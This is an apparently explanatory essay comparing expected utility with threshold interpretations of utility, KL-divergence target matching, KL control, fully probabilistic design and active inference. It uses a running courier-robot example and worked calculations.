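Conversely, any independent threshold defines a utility function by the same formula. An observer who sees only an agent's choices can't tell whether the agent is maximising expected utility or its chance of success. LiCalzi (1999) points out in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty* that the axioms only give each outcome a weight and leave its interpretation open.

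The mathematical part of the idea is older. In 1973, Berhold's *The Use of Distribution Functions to Represent Utility Functions* described bounded, increasing utility functions by distribution functions to calculate certainty equivalents (the sure amount that an agent finds as good as a lottery).

In the extreme case, the threshold is known for certain and the utility function is a single step, so a near miss is worth nothing and a surplus adds nothing. An investor with a fixed budget who only wants to maximise the chance of reaching a set sum will follow a strategy that *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) describes as essentially all-or-nothing. Uncertainty about the threshold smooths the step, so partial successes have some value.

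### Why lateness can be the likeliest threshold

Consider a second owner who minds lateness less, with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. The two translations now give quite different distributions:

| Outcome | Utility | Threshold probability | Target probability, $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Late | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Lost | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

This owner prefers punctual delivery, but "late" is the most likely threshold because the probability of a threshold between two outcomes is the difference between their utilities. Moving from a lost parcel to a late one adds 0.6 to utility, and moving from late to on time adds another 0.4. The threshold distribution therefore represents how much each step up the list is worth, while the exponential translation represents how good each outcome is. "Lost" has probability zero because every outcome would meet a threshold that low,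 so such a threshold can't help the robot choose between routes. For a continuous quantity such as money, the density of the threshold is what economists call marginal utility, the value of a little more.

Confusing the two distributions leads to bad decisions. If the robot applied the log-score rule to the threshold distribution, certain lateness would score log 0.6 and certain punctuality log 0.4, so it would try to be late. It would also treat any chance of loss as infinitely bad. If it instead treated the exponential target as a threshold distribution, it would give lateness a utility of 0.40 on the scale from 0 to 1. It would then choose an even gamble between punctual delivery and loss over certain lateness, although this owner would accept the gamble only if the chance of punctual delivery were above 60%.

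The threshold translation also avoids the two problems that made a reference measure necessary. Splitting "on time" by the colour of the recipient's pen only adds a step of height zero, because neither pen is better. Whether a delivery meets a threshold doesn't depend on how we measure the delivery. A trip that beats a limit of 30 minutes also beats the corresponding average speed, so Castagnoli and Li Calzi could apply any order-preserving change of scale to the outcomes and the threshold together without changing the probability of success. The translation also needs no temperature, because the threshold distribution has no more free numbers than the utility function.

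### Attitudes to risk

Suppose a contract pays between €0 and €100 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Utility then rises linearly with earnings, and the agent cares only about average earnings. Now suppose lower thresholds are more likely, with a density that falls linearly to zero at €100. A sure €50 meets the threshold with probability 0.75, while a coin toss between €0 and €100 meets it with probability 0.5. The agent takes the sure €50 because the threshold is more likely to be below €50 than above it. In general, a falling density makes the utility function flatten as earnings rise, so the agent is risk-averse. Castagnoli and Li Calzi compare this to believing in Murphy's Law, and Bordley and LiCalzi call it a conservative assessment of the threshold.

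A density with a peak in the middle gives an S-shaped utility function. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, a descriptive account of how people choose under risk, people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. An agent shows both tendencies if its threshold is probably close to what it already has. Suppose the threshold's density rises in a straight line from zero at a loss of €100 to a peak at no change, then falls in a straight line to zero at a gain of €100. A sure gain of €50 meets the threshold with probability 0.875, and a coin toss between nothing and €100 meets it with probability 0.75, so the agent takes the sure gain. A sure loss of €50 meets the threshold with probability 0.125, and a coin toss between no loss and a loss of €100 meets it with probability 0.25, so the agent chooses the coin toss.

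People also tend to feel losses more than equal gains, which in this model requires thresholds just below the current position to be more likely than those just above it. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest this could partly reflect who takes part in the experiments. Students have little money to lose, so a distribution centred on their current wealth has to extend further above it than below. This conjecture needs evidence about thresholds that doesn't come from the choices themselves, because any increasing, bounded utility curve corresponds to some threshold density. Finding a density that fits a known curve therefore doesn't explain the curve on its own.

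The threshold view is more informative about future attitudes to risk. Bordley and LiCalzi consider a normally distributed threshold whose centre drifts at random. If its variance is $v_0$ today and grows by $\sigma^2$ each period, it will be $v_0+t\sigma^2$ after $t$ periods, so the S-curve flattens over time. In the €100 example, an agent would give up a sure gain of €50 only for a better than 75% chance of €100. If the distribution were twice as wide, anything better than 58% would be enough. Someone planning for a distant date should therefore expect to be less cautious about gains by then, and less willing to gamble over losses.

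### Whether the threshold is real

Sometimes the threshold is a fact that the agent could discover. Government contractors often know it from exact specifications, while commercial firms have to guess what their customers will accept. If the recipient phones to say that a late parcel is fine, the first owner becomes certain that the threshold is "late", and the value of lateness rises from 0.36 to 1. This is an ordinary update on evidence, though it may look like a change of taste.

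For other goals, it is hard to say what threshold the agent is uncertain about. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the threshold could be what the agent would get by walking away from the choice, a survival level that it knows only roughly, or the prize that someone in its position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these interpretations fully convinces them.

Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility – Probability Duality*, use the same mathematics but do not treat the numbers as beliefs. For them, 0.36 only identifies the gamble that the owner finds as good as certain lateness, and they keep preferences separate from judgements about what is likely. This disagreement is close to a philosophical one about whether desires could be a kind of belief, which David Lewis denied. The two interpretations lead to the same choices as long as the threshold is independent and nobody learns anything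 about it.

Analysts normally hold one utility function fixed and compare many lotteries. Abbas and Matheson's own contribution is to also hold one lottery fixed and compare many utility functions. This leads them to the "aspiration equivalent", a fixed threshold that the lottery meets with probability equal to its expected utility. Suppose earnings are equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €100, and utility has the falling density described above. Expected utility is 2/3, and earnings exceed about €33 with probability 2/3, so the aspiration equivalent is about €33.

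The aspiration equivalent was proposed as a target for managers. A manager who picks the project with the best chance of meeting its own aspiration equivalent also picks the one with the highest expected utility for the firm. Using one fixed target for every project doesn't guarantee this. In the courier example, the robot is told only to be on time, so it takes the shortcut, although its owner would prefer the main road. But the proposal doesn't save any calculation, since someone has to work out a project's expected utility before setting its target.

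### Bounds and several attributes

The threshold and exponential translations each handle some utilities that the other cannot. The threshold translation needs utilities with both a floor and a ceiling. If each lost parcel lowers utility by one and there is no limit to how many the robot could lose, there is no worst value to set to zero. The exponential translation can handle this case. It fails, however, if $n$ paperclips have a utility of $1-1/(n+1)$, which rises forever but never reaches 1, because the exponentials of these utilities add up to infinity. The threshold translation works here, since the threshold probabilities for one, two and three paperclips are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and the whole series adds up to one.

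Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that Savage's full list of axioms implies bounded utilities, so requiring boundedness adds no restriction under those axioms. For an unbounded function, such as a straight line over all sums of money, Castagnoli and Li Calzi restrict it to a realistic range of prizes and rescale it within that range.

The outcomes must also form a ranking, and the interpretation can fail when each attribute of an outcome has its own threshold. Suppose the owner sends one copy of a document with each of two couriers. No arrivals are worth 0, one is worth 0.9, and two are worth 1. If success meant meeting a threshold for each courier, the probability that both thresholds require an arrival would have to be 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.8, which is impossible. Tsetlin and Winkler (2006), in *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, showed that a utility function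 over several attributes can't always be a cumulative distribution function.

In a more flexible form, utility depends on which thresholds the outcome meets. This form can handle the two copies by counting one arrival as nearly a full success. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares such rules to engineers' models of systems that fail when any part fails, or only when all parts do. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of a house that is worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if its location and facilities are both good enough.

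Tsetlin and Winkler also showed that even this form sometimes fails. Suppose a workshop can open with one box of parts from either of two suppliers, but needs two boxes from each to finish its order. Opening is worth 0.5 and finishing is worth 1. The first boxes are substitutes, while the second boxes add value only together. With one threshold per supplier and a fixed value for each combination of thresholds met, the suppliers would have to be substitutes throughout or complements throughout. A single threshold on the complete outcome still works if it has a 0.5 probability of being "open" and a 0.5 probability of being "finished". The failure therefore limits how far we can break a goal into parts, but does not affect the original theorem.

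### Thresholds that depend on events

The equivalence with expected utility requires the threshold to be independent of the outcome, and real thresholds often aren't. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor who needs a return of 8% if inflation is high and 3% if it is low, where both are equally likely. One portfolio returns 9% under high inflation and 4% under low inflation, and a second does the reverse. Both have equal chances of returning 9% and 4%, so they have the same expected utility under any utility function over returns. But the first always meets the investor's needs, while the second meets them only half the time.

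Redescribing the outcomes can sometimes restore independence. The investor needs a real return of about 2% whether inflation is 6% or 1%, so ordinary expected utility over real returns can represent the preference. When no redescription restores independence, the threshold model is more general than expected utility with one fixed utility function.

Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2005), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, worked out how much more general than expected utility the model is when the threshold may be correlated with the state of the world. Their main axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a result that two plans share in some circumstances shouldn't affect the choice between them. If at least three states matter to the agent and some technical conditions hold, its preferences satisfy this principle exactly when it can be described as maximising its chance of meeting such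 a threshold. This is equivalent to letting the utility of a sum of money vary with the state. To get back to ordinary expected utility, they also require comparisons between improvements to come out the same in every state, which makes the threshold independent of the state.

The extra freedom makes beliefs harder to identify. *On representation of preferences à la Debreu* (Castagnoli, De Donno and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who values bets on a die by multiplying each prize by the number that wins it and adding up the results. This person could think the die is fair and care six times as much about money won on a six as about money won on a one. Or they could value money equally in all cases and think a six is six times as likely as a one. They would make the same choices between bets either way.

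A threshold can even depend on the options offered, and LiCalzi used this to explain the Allais paradox. In one version, 82% of people preferred a sure 2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Adding a 66% chance of 2,400 to both options in the second pair gives the first pair, so the two majority choices together violate independence. LiCalzi starts with a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2,500, and supposes that the offer of a sure 2,400 shifts some of the probability to exactly 2,400. The sure sum always meets a threshold of 2,400, while the lottery misses it 1% of the time. Shifting about 27% of the probability is enough to make the sure sum the better choice. Without a sure offer, the threshold keeps its original distribution, which makes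 the 33% chance of 2,500 the better choice.

This explains intuitively why certainty attracts people, but LiCalzi chose the size of the shift to fit the choices. To explain the corresponding pattern for losses, he also had to assume that people facing losses want to do strictly better than the threshold. The agent no longer has a single utility function, because its utilities change with the menu.

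## Matching a distribution instead of maximising a score

LiCalzi let the threshold depend on the menu because people's choices in Allais's problem violate the independence axiom. An agent that follows the matching rule also violates the axiom, for the simpler reason that the rule rewards uncertainty.

### The entropy bonus

Suppose the target comes from utilities by the exponential translation, so that $\log p(x)=b\,u(x)-\log Z$. Substituting this into the KL divergence and dividing by $b$ gives

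$$\frac{1}{b}D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac{\log Z}{b}-\Big[EU(q)+\frac{1}{b}H(q)\Big]$$

Because the term with $Z$ is the same for every action, the action that minimises the divergence also maximises expected utility plus $1/b$ (the temperature) times the entropy of the forecast.

Suppose a tunnel opens through which the courier robot always delivers on time. The tunnel's outcomes have a divergence of $-\log 0.7=0.357$ from the owner's target, while the main road's have a divergence of only 0.029. The matching robot therefore keeps using the main road, where three parcels in ten are late and one in ten disappears. The main road's expected utility is 0.292 lower than the tunnel's, but its entropy of 0.898 is worth 0.461 at the owner's temperature of 0.514. If the robot could choose any mix of outcomes, it would deliver exactly 70% of parcels on time and 20% late, and lose the other 10%, because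 only that mix has zero divergence.

A sharper target weakens the effect:

| $b$ | Temperature | Parcels lost at zero divergence | Divergence, tunnel | Divergence, main road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 26% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.946 | 0.51 | 10% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.002 | 2.02 |

The robot switches to the tunnel when $b$ passes about 3.1. Millidge and colleagues note that the two rules become identical in the limit of a very sharply peaked target. Short of that limit, a robot with full control still loses some parcels on purpose, about one in 22,000 when $b$ is 10. The temperature, which had no effect under the log-score rule, is part of the goal under the matching rule because it sets how much utility the robot will give up for a less predictable result.

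Matching avoids the reversal that the recipient's pens caused under the log-score rule. Splitting "on time" by pen halves both the forecast probability and the target probability, which leaves their ratio, and therefore each route's divergence, unchanged. The pens do matter if the owner starts from utilities, because the rebuilt target has a larger share of punctual deliveries, and a matching robot will then aim for 82% on time instead of 70%. An owner needs a reference measure to apply the log-score rule to a target or the matching rule to utilities.

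### Averaging over the target instead of the forecast

In an online exchange about active inference, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the exponential translation and added that maximising expected log probability is then the same as maximising expected utility. A commenter, vV_Vv, disagreed and offered a counterexample with two possible states of the world, which have utilities of 0.001 and 0. Action A brings about the better state with probability 0.99 and action B with probability 0.5, so A has the higher expected utility. With $b=1$, the target distribution is almost uniform, at 0.50025 and 0.49975. vV_Vv calculated scores of −2.31 for A and −0.69 for B, which makes B the better action.

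These scores come from averaging over the target, $\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$. The log-score rule averages over the forecast, $\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$, and gives −0.69266 for A and −0.69315 for B. A scores higher by 0.00049, which is exactly the difference in expected utility, so Christiano's statement was correct. vV_Vv knew that swapping the distributions would make A score higher, but objected that inference doesn't normally work that way. That is true for a statistician, who adjusts a model to fit data from a fixed source, but an agent adjusts what happens to fit a fixed target.

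Christiano then agreed that his formulation favours actions that generate a lot of entropy. He conceded too much, because the matching rule has this tendency but the log-score rule does not. A's divergence from the target is 0.64 and B's is almost zero, so a matching agent picks B, a coin toss, and gives up nearly all its control over the result.

Reversing the two arguments of the divergence, to get $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, produces a third rule. The target's entropy is the same for every action, so minimising the reversed divergence is the same as maximising vV_Vv's score. This rule gives bizarre results for the courier. The tunnel gives lateness a probability of zero where the target gives it 0.2, so its reversed divergence is infinite. A robot following this rule would prefer a route that lost 99% of parcels to the tunnel, provided that some of the rest were late and some were on time. Sharpening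 the target doesn't help, because the exponential translation never produces a zero. The matching rule heavily penalises results that are more likely than the target allows, while the reversed rule heavily penalises ruling out results that the target includes.

### Preferring the coin toss

Suppose the target distribution gives two outcomes a probability of one half each. Bringing about either outcome for certain has a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.693, from the target, while tossing a fair coin between them has a divergence of zero. An agent that minimises divergence is therefore indifferent between the two certain outcomes but strictly prefers the toss. No expected utility maximiser can have these preferences, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, so if those are equal, the toss has the same utility as either outcome.

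Changing the target slightly, to 0.51 and 0.49, produces a reversal of preference. The agent now prefers the first outcome for certain (a divergence of 0.673) to the second for certain (0.713). If each option is mixed half and half with the first outcome, the first option is unchanged and the second becomes a fair coin toss with a divergence of 0.0002. The agent then prefers the second mixture, which violates the independence axiom.

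Some people would defend such a preference. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described someone who has to give an indivisible good to one of two people and would rather toss a coin than choose. Mark Machina later told the story about a parent. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, gives a version with one kidney and two patients, in which the kidney is worth 1 to whoever receives it. The total is 1 if the kidney goes straight to either patient, and still 1 if a coin toss gives each an expected 0.5. John Harsanyi had derived this way of adding up welfare from the axioms of expected utility, and on his account the toss gains nothing, which Segal finds strange. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the example and shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances are inconsistent with the independence axiom. The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant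 also rejects the axiom, partly for reasons of fairness.

A defender of expected utility can answer by describing the outcomes more finely. "The second patient gets the kidney after a fair toss" is then a different and better outcome than "the second patient gets the kidney because the doctor said so". The toss leads to a better outcome whichever way it lands, so preferring it doesn't violate independence. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that Diamond's case calls for carefully described outcomes, but points out that this leaves open how to redescribe them and whether anyone can do it without contradiction. For instance, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one in which the first patient is certain to get the kidney after a fair toss. That lottery is contradictory, because a toss with a certain winner isn't fair.

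Even if fairness justifies breaking the axiom, it doesn't justify the courier's randomness. The doctor has a reason to toss the coin because two people have equal claims and the toss gives each of them a chance. The entropy bonus doesn't depend on who benefits, so a matching robot also gets one for making a parcel's arrival unpredictable, even though this satisfies no claim of the owner or the recipient.

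### After the coin has landed

Suppose the doctor tosses the coin and the first patient wins. If the doctor judges the options afresh by the same uniform target, giving the kidney to the first patient has a divergence of 0.693 and tossing again has a divergence of zero. So the doctor tosses again, and has the same reason to do so after every toss. A doctor who would pay a small fee for the first toss would keep paying, and nobody would get the kidney. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, which means that an agent makes a plan and then wants to abandon it, even though the plan allowed for everything that has happened.

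Machina replied that the argument tacitly assumes an agent must evaluate what remains of a decision as if the risks already run had never existed. Following Peter Hammond, Machina calls this assumption consequentialism. An agent that violates independence already denies that the parts of a lottery can be valued separately, so it has no reason to accept the same separation over time. For example, a parent who draws lots between two children can tell the loser that they had their chance. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes the reply with approval. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports Machina with a different argument. If an agent values an uncertain prospect in its own right, and not only for the outcomes it may lead to, critics can't show that its behaviour over time is irrational. Their usual objection is that such agents end up badly off by their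 own standards.

The reply works only for an agent that keeps track of the past, and a target distribution can do this. Let each outcome include the toss as well as the recipient, and give a probability of one half to "heads, first patient" and one half to "tails, second patient". Once the coin has landed heads, the target conditional on heads gives the kidney to the first patient with certainty. Handing it over has a divergence of zero. Another toss could lead to "heads, second patient", which has a target probability of zero, so its divergence is infinite. The general version is the chain rule for KL divergence, where $x$ is what happens first and $y$ is what happens next:

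$$D_{KL}\big(q(x,y)\,\|\,p(x,y)\big)=D_{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)+\sum_x q(x)\,D_{KL}\big(q(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|x)\big)$$

After $x$ has happened, the agent can affect only the term for $x$ in the sum, and that term doesn't depend on what would have followed a different $x$. So an agent that matches complete histories and conditions its target on the past has no reason to abandon its plan. The endless tossing comes from reapplying a target for final outcomes at every step.

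### How people guess

Millidge and colleagues illustrated the difference between the two rules with a two-peaked target, the sum of two normal distributions centred on 1 and 4 with variances of 1 and 0.4. They then had a computer adjust a forecast of the same form under each rule. Under the log-score rule, the forecast collapsed into an extremely narrow spike at the target's highest point. Under the matching rule, it reproduced both peaks almost exactly. No environment limited the forecast's shape, so the simulation illustrates the two formulas but provides no evidence about which rule works better.

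Millidge and colleagues also apply the matching rule to people. In a common experiment, one option pays off 90% of the time and another pays off 10% of the time. Anyone who wants as many payoffs as possible should always choose the first. Many people choose it only about 90% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. They get a payoff on about 82% of trials instead of 90%. According to Millidge and colleagues, minimising a divergence produces exactly this behaviour, so it needn't be simply irrational.

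They give no derivation, and whether the claim holds depends on what the target covers. If it covers payoffs, and the options pay off 90% and 10% of the time, an agent that chooses the better option with probability $a$ wins with probability $0.1+0.8a$. To match its target, the agent sets $a$ to bring this as close as possible to the target. A target of 82% gives an $a$ of 0.9, as in the experiments. A target of 70% gives 0.75, and with a target of 90% or more the agent always chooses the better option. When the options pay off 70% and 30% of the time, probability matching wins on 58% of trials, so the target would have to be 58%, and no fixed target for payoffs gives probability matching in both experiments.

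Exact probability matching follows if the target distribution includes the choices themselves and gives each one a probability equal to its share of the payoffs. But such a target already contains the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

Millidge and colleagues make a stronger argument about changing environments. They accept that matching earns slightly less when the payoffs are fixed and there is nothing to learn, but argue that the exploration it brings (which they trace to the entropy term) can more than make up for the loss when payoffs change or follow a hidden pattern. Other psychologists had already suggested that people who match probabilities are looking for patterns. This could explain why the habit persists, but it treats varied choices as a way to learn, which an ordinary utility maximiser would also value. Millidge and colleagues call for experiments to establish which rule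 people follow, if either.

### An aim, a cost or an error

The formula "expected utility plus temperature times entropy" fits at least three kinds of agent. One wants a spread of results. Another wants the best result but finds it hard to work out or bring about. A third is prone to mistakes, which become rarer as more is at stake. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) describes a tradition that uses formulas of this type as a rule for agents that have limited capacity to process information or can't fully trust their models. This tradition includes Ortega and Braun's decision-maker, who stays near a default because changing course takes resources. Such an agent produces a spread of results because of its limits. Active inference, the other tradition the paper compares, aims to turn the choice of action into a problem of inference.

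We can tell these agents apart by whether they use the tunnel. A robot that wants a spread of results refuses it even if using it takes no effort or thought, while a robot that finds planning effortful uses it. Extra time to think also narrows the second robot's choices but doesn't affect the first's. An experimenter could run the same test on people who match probabilities by offering them an assistant that always picks the better option, since anyone who accepts wasn't matching for its own sake.

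*On The Independence Axiom* compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers eventually dropped. The independence axiom can also be dropped without contradiction, but an owner deciding how to instruct a courier still needs a reason to want parcels lost.

There are goals for which the matching rule is plainly right. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022), a survey, cites work on flexible power demand and on appliances that cycle on and off. If every refrigerator in a city follows the same randomised policy, the probability that one of them is running becomes the share of them running at that moment. A grid operator wants that share to be near some set value and would be alarmed if they all started together. A single refrigerator that is on with probability 0.3 is of no interest to anybody, but a million of them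 are a steady load. (A target can also describe many runs of one agent, which raises further questions about what counts as an outcome.)

### KL control

Most control engineers who use the rule don't want randomness either. They get sensible behaviour by building the target around what the system would do if left alone.

In KL control, the agent chooses the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009), the penalty at each step is the sum of a term for the current state and the KL divergence of the agent's chosen probabilities from the "passive dynamics", meaning the system's behaviour without control. The agent can't make moves that are impossible under the passive dynamics, so it can't jump straight to its goal.

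Todorov's simplest example is a coin that is fair if left alone, where heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. Leaving the coin alone has an expected cost of 0.5. Forcing it to land tails every time removes that cost but adds a divergence of 0.693. The best policy is to bias the coin so that it lands heads 27% of the time, which gives a total of 0.38 for expected cost plus divergence.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that the total cost over a whole path is a single KL divergence. Writing $m$ for the passive dynamics and $R$ for the summed cost of the states along a path, the best distribution over paths is

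$$p(\text{path})=\frac{m(\text{path})\,e^{-R(\text{path})}}{Z}$$

This is the exponential translation with the passive dynamics as the reference measure and the negative cost as the utility. An agent that is free to set its transition probabilities can match this target exactly, and its total cost is then $-\log Z$.

The attraction for engineers is speed. Normally the value of a state depends on the best action there, which depends on the values of the next states, so a computer has to search over actions again and again. In KL control, calculus supplies the best action. The agent multiplies each passive probability by the "desirability" $z$ of the state it leads to, where $z$ is the exponential of minus the future cost, and rescales the results to add up to one. The desirabilities satisfy a linear equation, with $c(x)$ as the cost of state $x$:

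$$z(x)=e^{-c(x)}\sum_{x'}m(x'|x)\,z(x')$$

Todorov used this method to find the shortest paths to one destination on a map of the internet with 190,914 nodes. He set the cost of each state to 40, which made the control cost relatively small and is equivalent to using a very sharp target. Every path length was correct after rounding down, and the calculation was about five times as fast as ordinary dynamic programming. He also translated a standard machine-repair problem into this form and back. The resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the best one, while a random policy performed 64% worse.

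At moderate temperatures, the entropy bonus makes the agent prefer states that leave it more options. If two states are equally far from the goal, the one with several good routes onwards has the lower future cost, because the agent can act more randomly there. Todorov presents this as a preference for error tolerance, which is useful for a robot whose movements are noisy.

The temperature can also change which goal agents pursue. Kappen and colleagues placed two simulated hunters on a five-by-five grid, with a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. Each hare counts for 2, and the stag counts for 10 but takes both hunters to catch. At a temperature of 10, each hunter went after a hare. At 0.1, they caught the stag together. In larger simulations with ten hunters, the switch was abrupt, near a temperature of 1. The program used the distribution to plan the hunters' moves, always choosing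 the most probable next position and using chance only to break ties. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* models decisions in the brain with the same trade-off, in which the agent maximises reward minus a multiple of the divergence from a default policy. As the multiple shrinks to zero, the agent pursues reward alone.

In physical systems the divergence often doesn't reflect a preference for variety. Suppose noise pushes an object around and the agent can add a force. The force shifts the normal distribution of the object's next position but can't change its width, so the entropy of that position is the same for every action. The divergence from the passive dynamics is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, which is the quadratic energy penalty that engineers already use. A shift of one standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.5, and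 a shift of two gives 2.

However, this formulation ties the penalty for effort to the noise. The penalty is smaller for pushing in noisier directions, regardless of how much energy the motors actually use. Kappen and colleagues say many control problems fall outside this class, because when the dynamics and the penalty for control are both given in advance, there may be no passive dynamics that fit them.

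### Fully probabilistic design

Kárný's method, fully probabilistic design, also includes actions in the target distribution. In Kungurtsev and Russo's account, the forecast for the whole system is the product, over all time steps, of the probability of the environment's response to each action and the probability that the agent chooses that action. The designer's ideal distribution covers the same states and actions. The chain rule lets the agent work out its policy one step at a time, backwards from the last step.

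With a single step, the solution is short. Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the ideal probability of action $a$, and $D(a)$ the divergence of that action's predicted outcomes from the ideal ones. The best policy is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{-D(a)}$$

If the courier's owner has no view about routes, $\pi_0$ is one half for each. Given divergences of 0.029 for the main road and 0.212 for the shortcut, the robot then takes the main road 55% of the time and the shortcut 45%. A utility maximiser would never take the shortcut. With a target sharpened to $b=100$, the robot takes the main road 98% of the time.

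*Axiomatisation of fully probabilistic design* (Kárný and Kroupa, 2012) claims that the method is a "proper extension" of standard Bayesian decision making, in which an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and minimises expected loss. *Fully probabilistic design of strategies with estimator* (Kárný, 2022) repeats the claim, and *Axiomatisation of Fully Probabilistic Design Revisited* (Kárný, 2020) describes KL control as a popular special case that others proposed independently. *Fully Probabilistic Design* (Kárný, 2007) gives the original motive, which is the objection that existing axioms don't fit closed loops, where the agent's actions influence the distributions that describe them. The objection is reasonable against Savage's axioms, in which the agent's choice has no effect on which state of the world is true, but weaker against von Neumann and Morgenstern, who allow every action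 to bring about a different lottery.

A proper extension of a theory must cover everything the old theory covers, and something more. Kárný's method meets the second requirement because it can rank a coin toss between two outcomes above getting either outcome for certain.

No fixed target distribution over outcomes can reproduce an expected utility maximiser's whole ranking of lotteries, if the maximiser cares which outcome occurs. A matching agent most prefers the lottery that equals its target, whereas the maximiser most prefers the certainty of the best outcome. For the two to agree, the target must put all its probability on the best outcome. Every lottery with a chance of anything else then has an infinite divergence from the target, so the agent can't rank those lotteries. A courier with that target would use the tunnel but couldn't choose between the main road and the shortcut. In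 a single problem, the designer can always give the best action a probability of one in $\pi_0$, but that requires solving the problem first.

The method also lacked discounting, a common feature of standard problems that gives later losses less weight than earlier ones. *Discounted fully probabilistic design of decision rules* notes this omission and adds discounting.

A designer can make the matching rule approximate expected utility as closely as the task requires by sharpening the target. With three outcomes, the entropy of a forecast is at most 1.099, so the bonus is at most $1.099/b$ in utility. At $b=100$ that is 0.011, and the robot will correctly rank any two routes whose expected utilities differ by more than this. The main road and the shortcut differ by 0.04, so it ranks them correctly.

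## Expected free energy and the value of information

The matching rule rewards unpredictability from any source, including noise. Active inference agents usually follow a related rule that rewards unpredictability only if they can learn from it. They score each plan by its expected free energy, where lower is better. For a suitable target, minimizing this score amounts to maximizing expected utility plus a bonus for information.

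### Risk and ambiguity

The definition separates observations $o$ from hidden states $s$, which are features of the world that the agent can't see and has to infer. For the courier robot, a late delivery is an observation, and the traffic jam that caused it is a hidden state. For each plan, the agent has a forecast $q(s)$ of the states and a forecast $q(o|s)$ of what it would observe in each state. Together these give a forecast $q(o)$ of the observations. If the target $p(o)$ also covers observations, the plan's expected free energy is

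$$G=\underbrace{D_{KL}\big(q(o)\,\|\,p(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\sum_s q(s)\,H\big(q(o|s)\big)}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the divergence that the matching rule minimises. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) compares avoiding ambiguity to searching for lost keys under a streetlight, where looking will show whether the keys are there.

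To find the bonus, we split the risk into its two parts, $-\sum_o q(o)\log p(o)$ and $-H(q(o))$, and group the entropies:

$$G=-\sum_o q(o)\log p(o)-\Big[H\big(q(o)\big)-\sum_s q(s)\,H\big(q(o|s)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket contains the total uncertainty about observations minus the part that is noise. What remains is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the state. By Bayes' rule, $q(o|s)/q(o)=q(s|o)/q(s)$, so the bracket also equals the expected information gain, which is the average divergence of the agent's beliefs about the state after an observation from its beliefs before:

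$$G=-\sum_o q(o)\log p(o)-\sum_o q(o)\,D_{KL}\big(q(s|o)\,\|\,q(s)\big)$$

Minimising $G$ therefore means following the log-score rule with a bonus for information. The equality assumes that the agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and that its target is a distribution over observations. Champion, Bowman and colleagues prove the equality in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. They also show that if the risk is measured over hidden states, the form with the information bonus is only a lower bound.

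The ambiguity term can stop the robot from losing parcels for the sake of variety. In one version of the earlier choice between the main road and the tunnel, which always delivers on time, the main road's results are pure noise. In another version, each result has its own hidden cause, so seeing the result reveals the cause.

| Route | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
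| Main road, pure noise | 0.029 | 0.898 | 0.927 |
| Main road, a hidden cause for each result | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 |

If the results are noise, the robot takes the tunnel, as an expected utility maximiser would. If they reveal hidden causes, it takes the main road to learn about those causes and loses parcels as a result, even if it will never make another delivery.

### What a useless fact is worth

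If the target comes from utilities by the exponential translation, minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising

$$EU(q)+\frac{1}{b}\,(\text{expected information gain})$$

An expected utility maximiser also gives up reward to get information, but only if the information could improve its decisions. In 1966 Ronald Howard defined the value of information as the reward a decision-maker would give up to have a clairvoyant resolve its uncertainty. For a less reliable source, the value is the expected utility of deciding after hearing from it, minus the expected utility of deciding now. This difference is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it hears.

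Suppose the recipient is waiting at the north gate or the south gate, with equal probability, and thieves take any parcel left at the wrong one. If the robot guesses, its expected utility is 0.5. If it phones the recipient first, its expected utility is 1, so the call is worth 0.5. With the owner's $b$ of 1.946, the call is worth 0.97 in log-target units.

Suppose a playing card lies face down in the depot and is equally likely to be red or black. The colour has nothing to do with deliveries, and the target assigns the same probability to the robot seeing red, black or the back of the card. Learning the colour provides one bit of information, as learning the recipient's location does. This information is worth nothing to an expected utility maximiser, but it is worth $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to an agent that minimises expected free energy.

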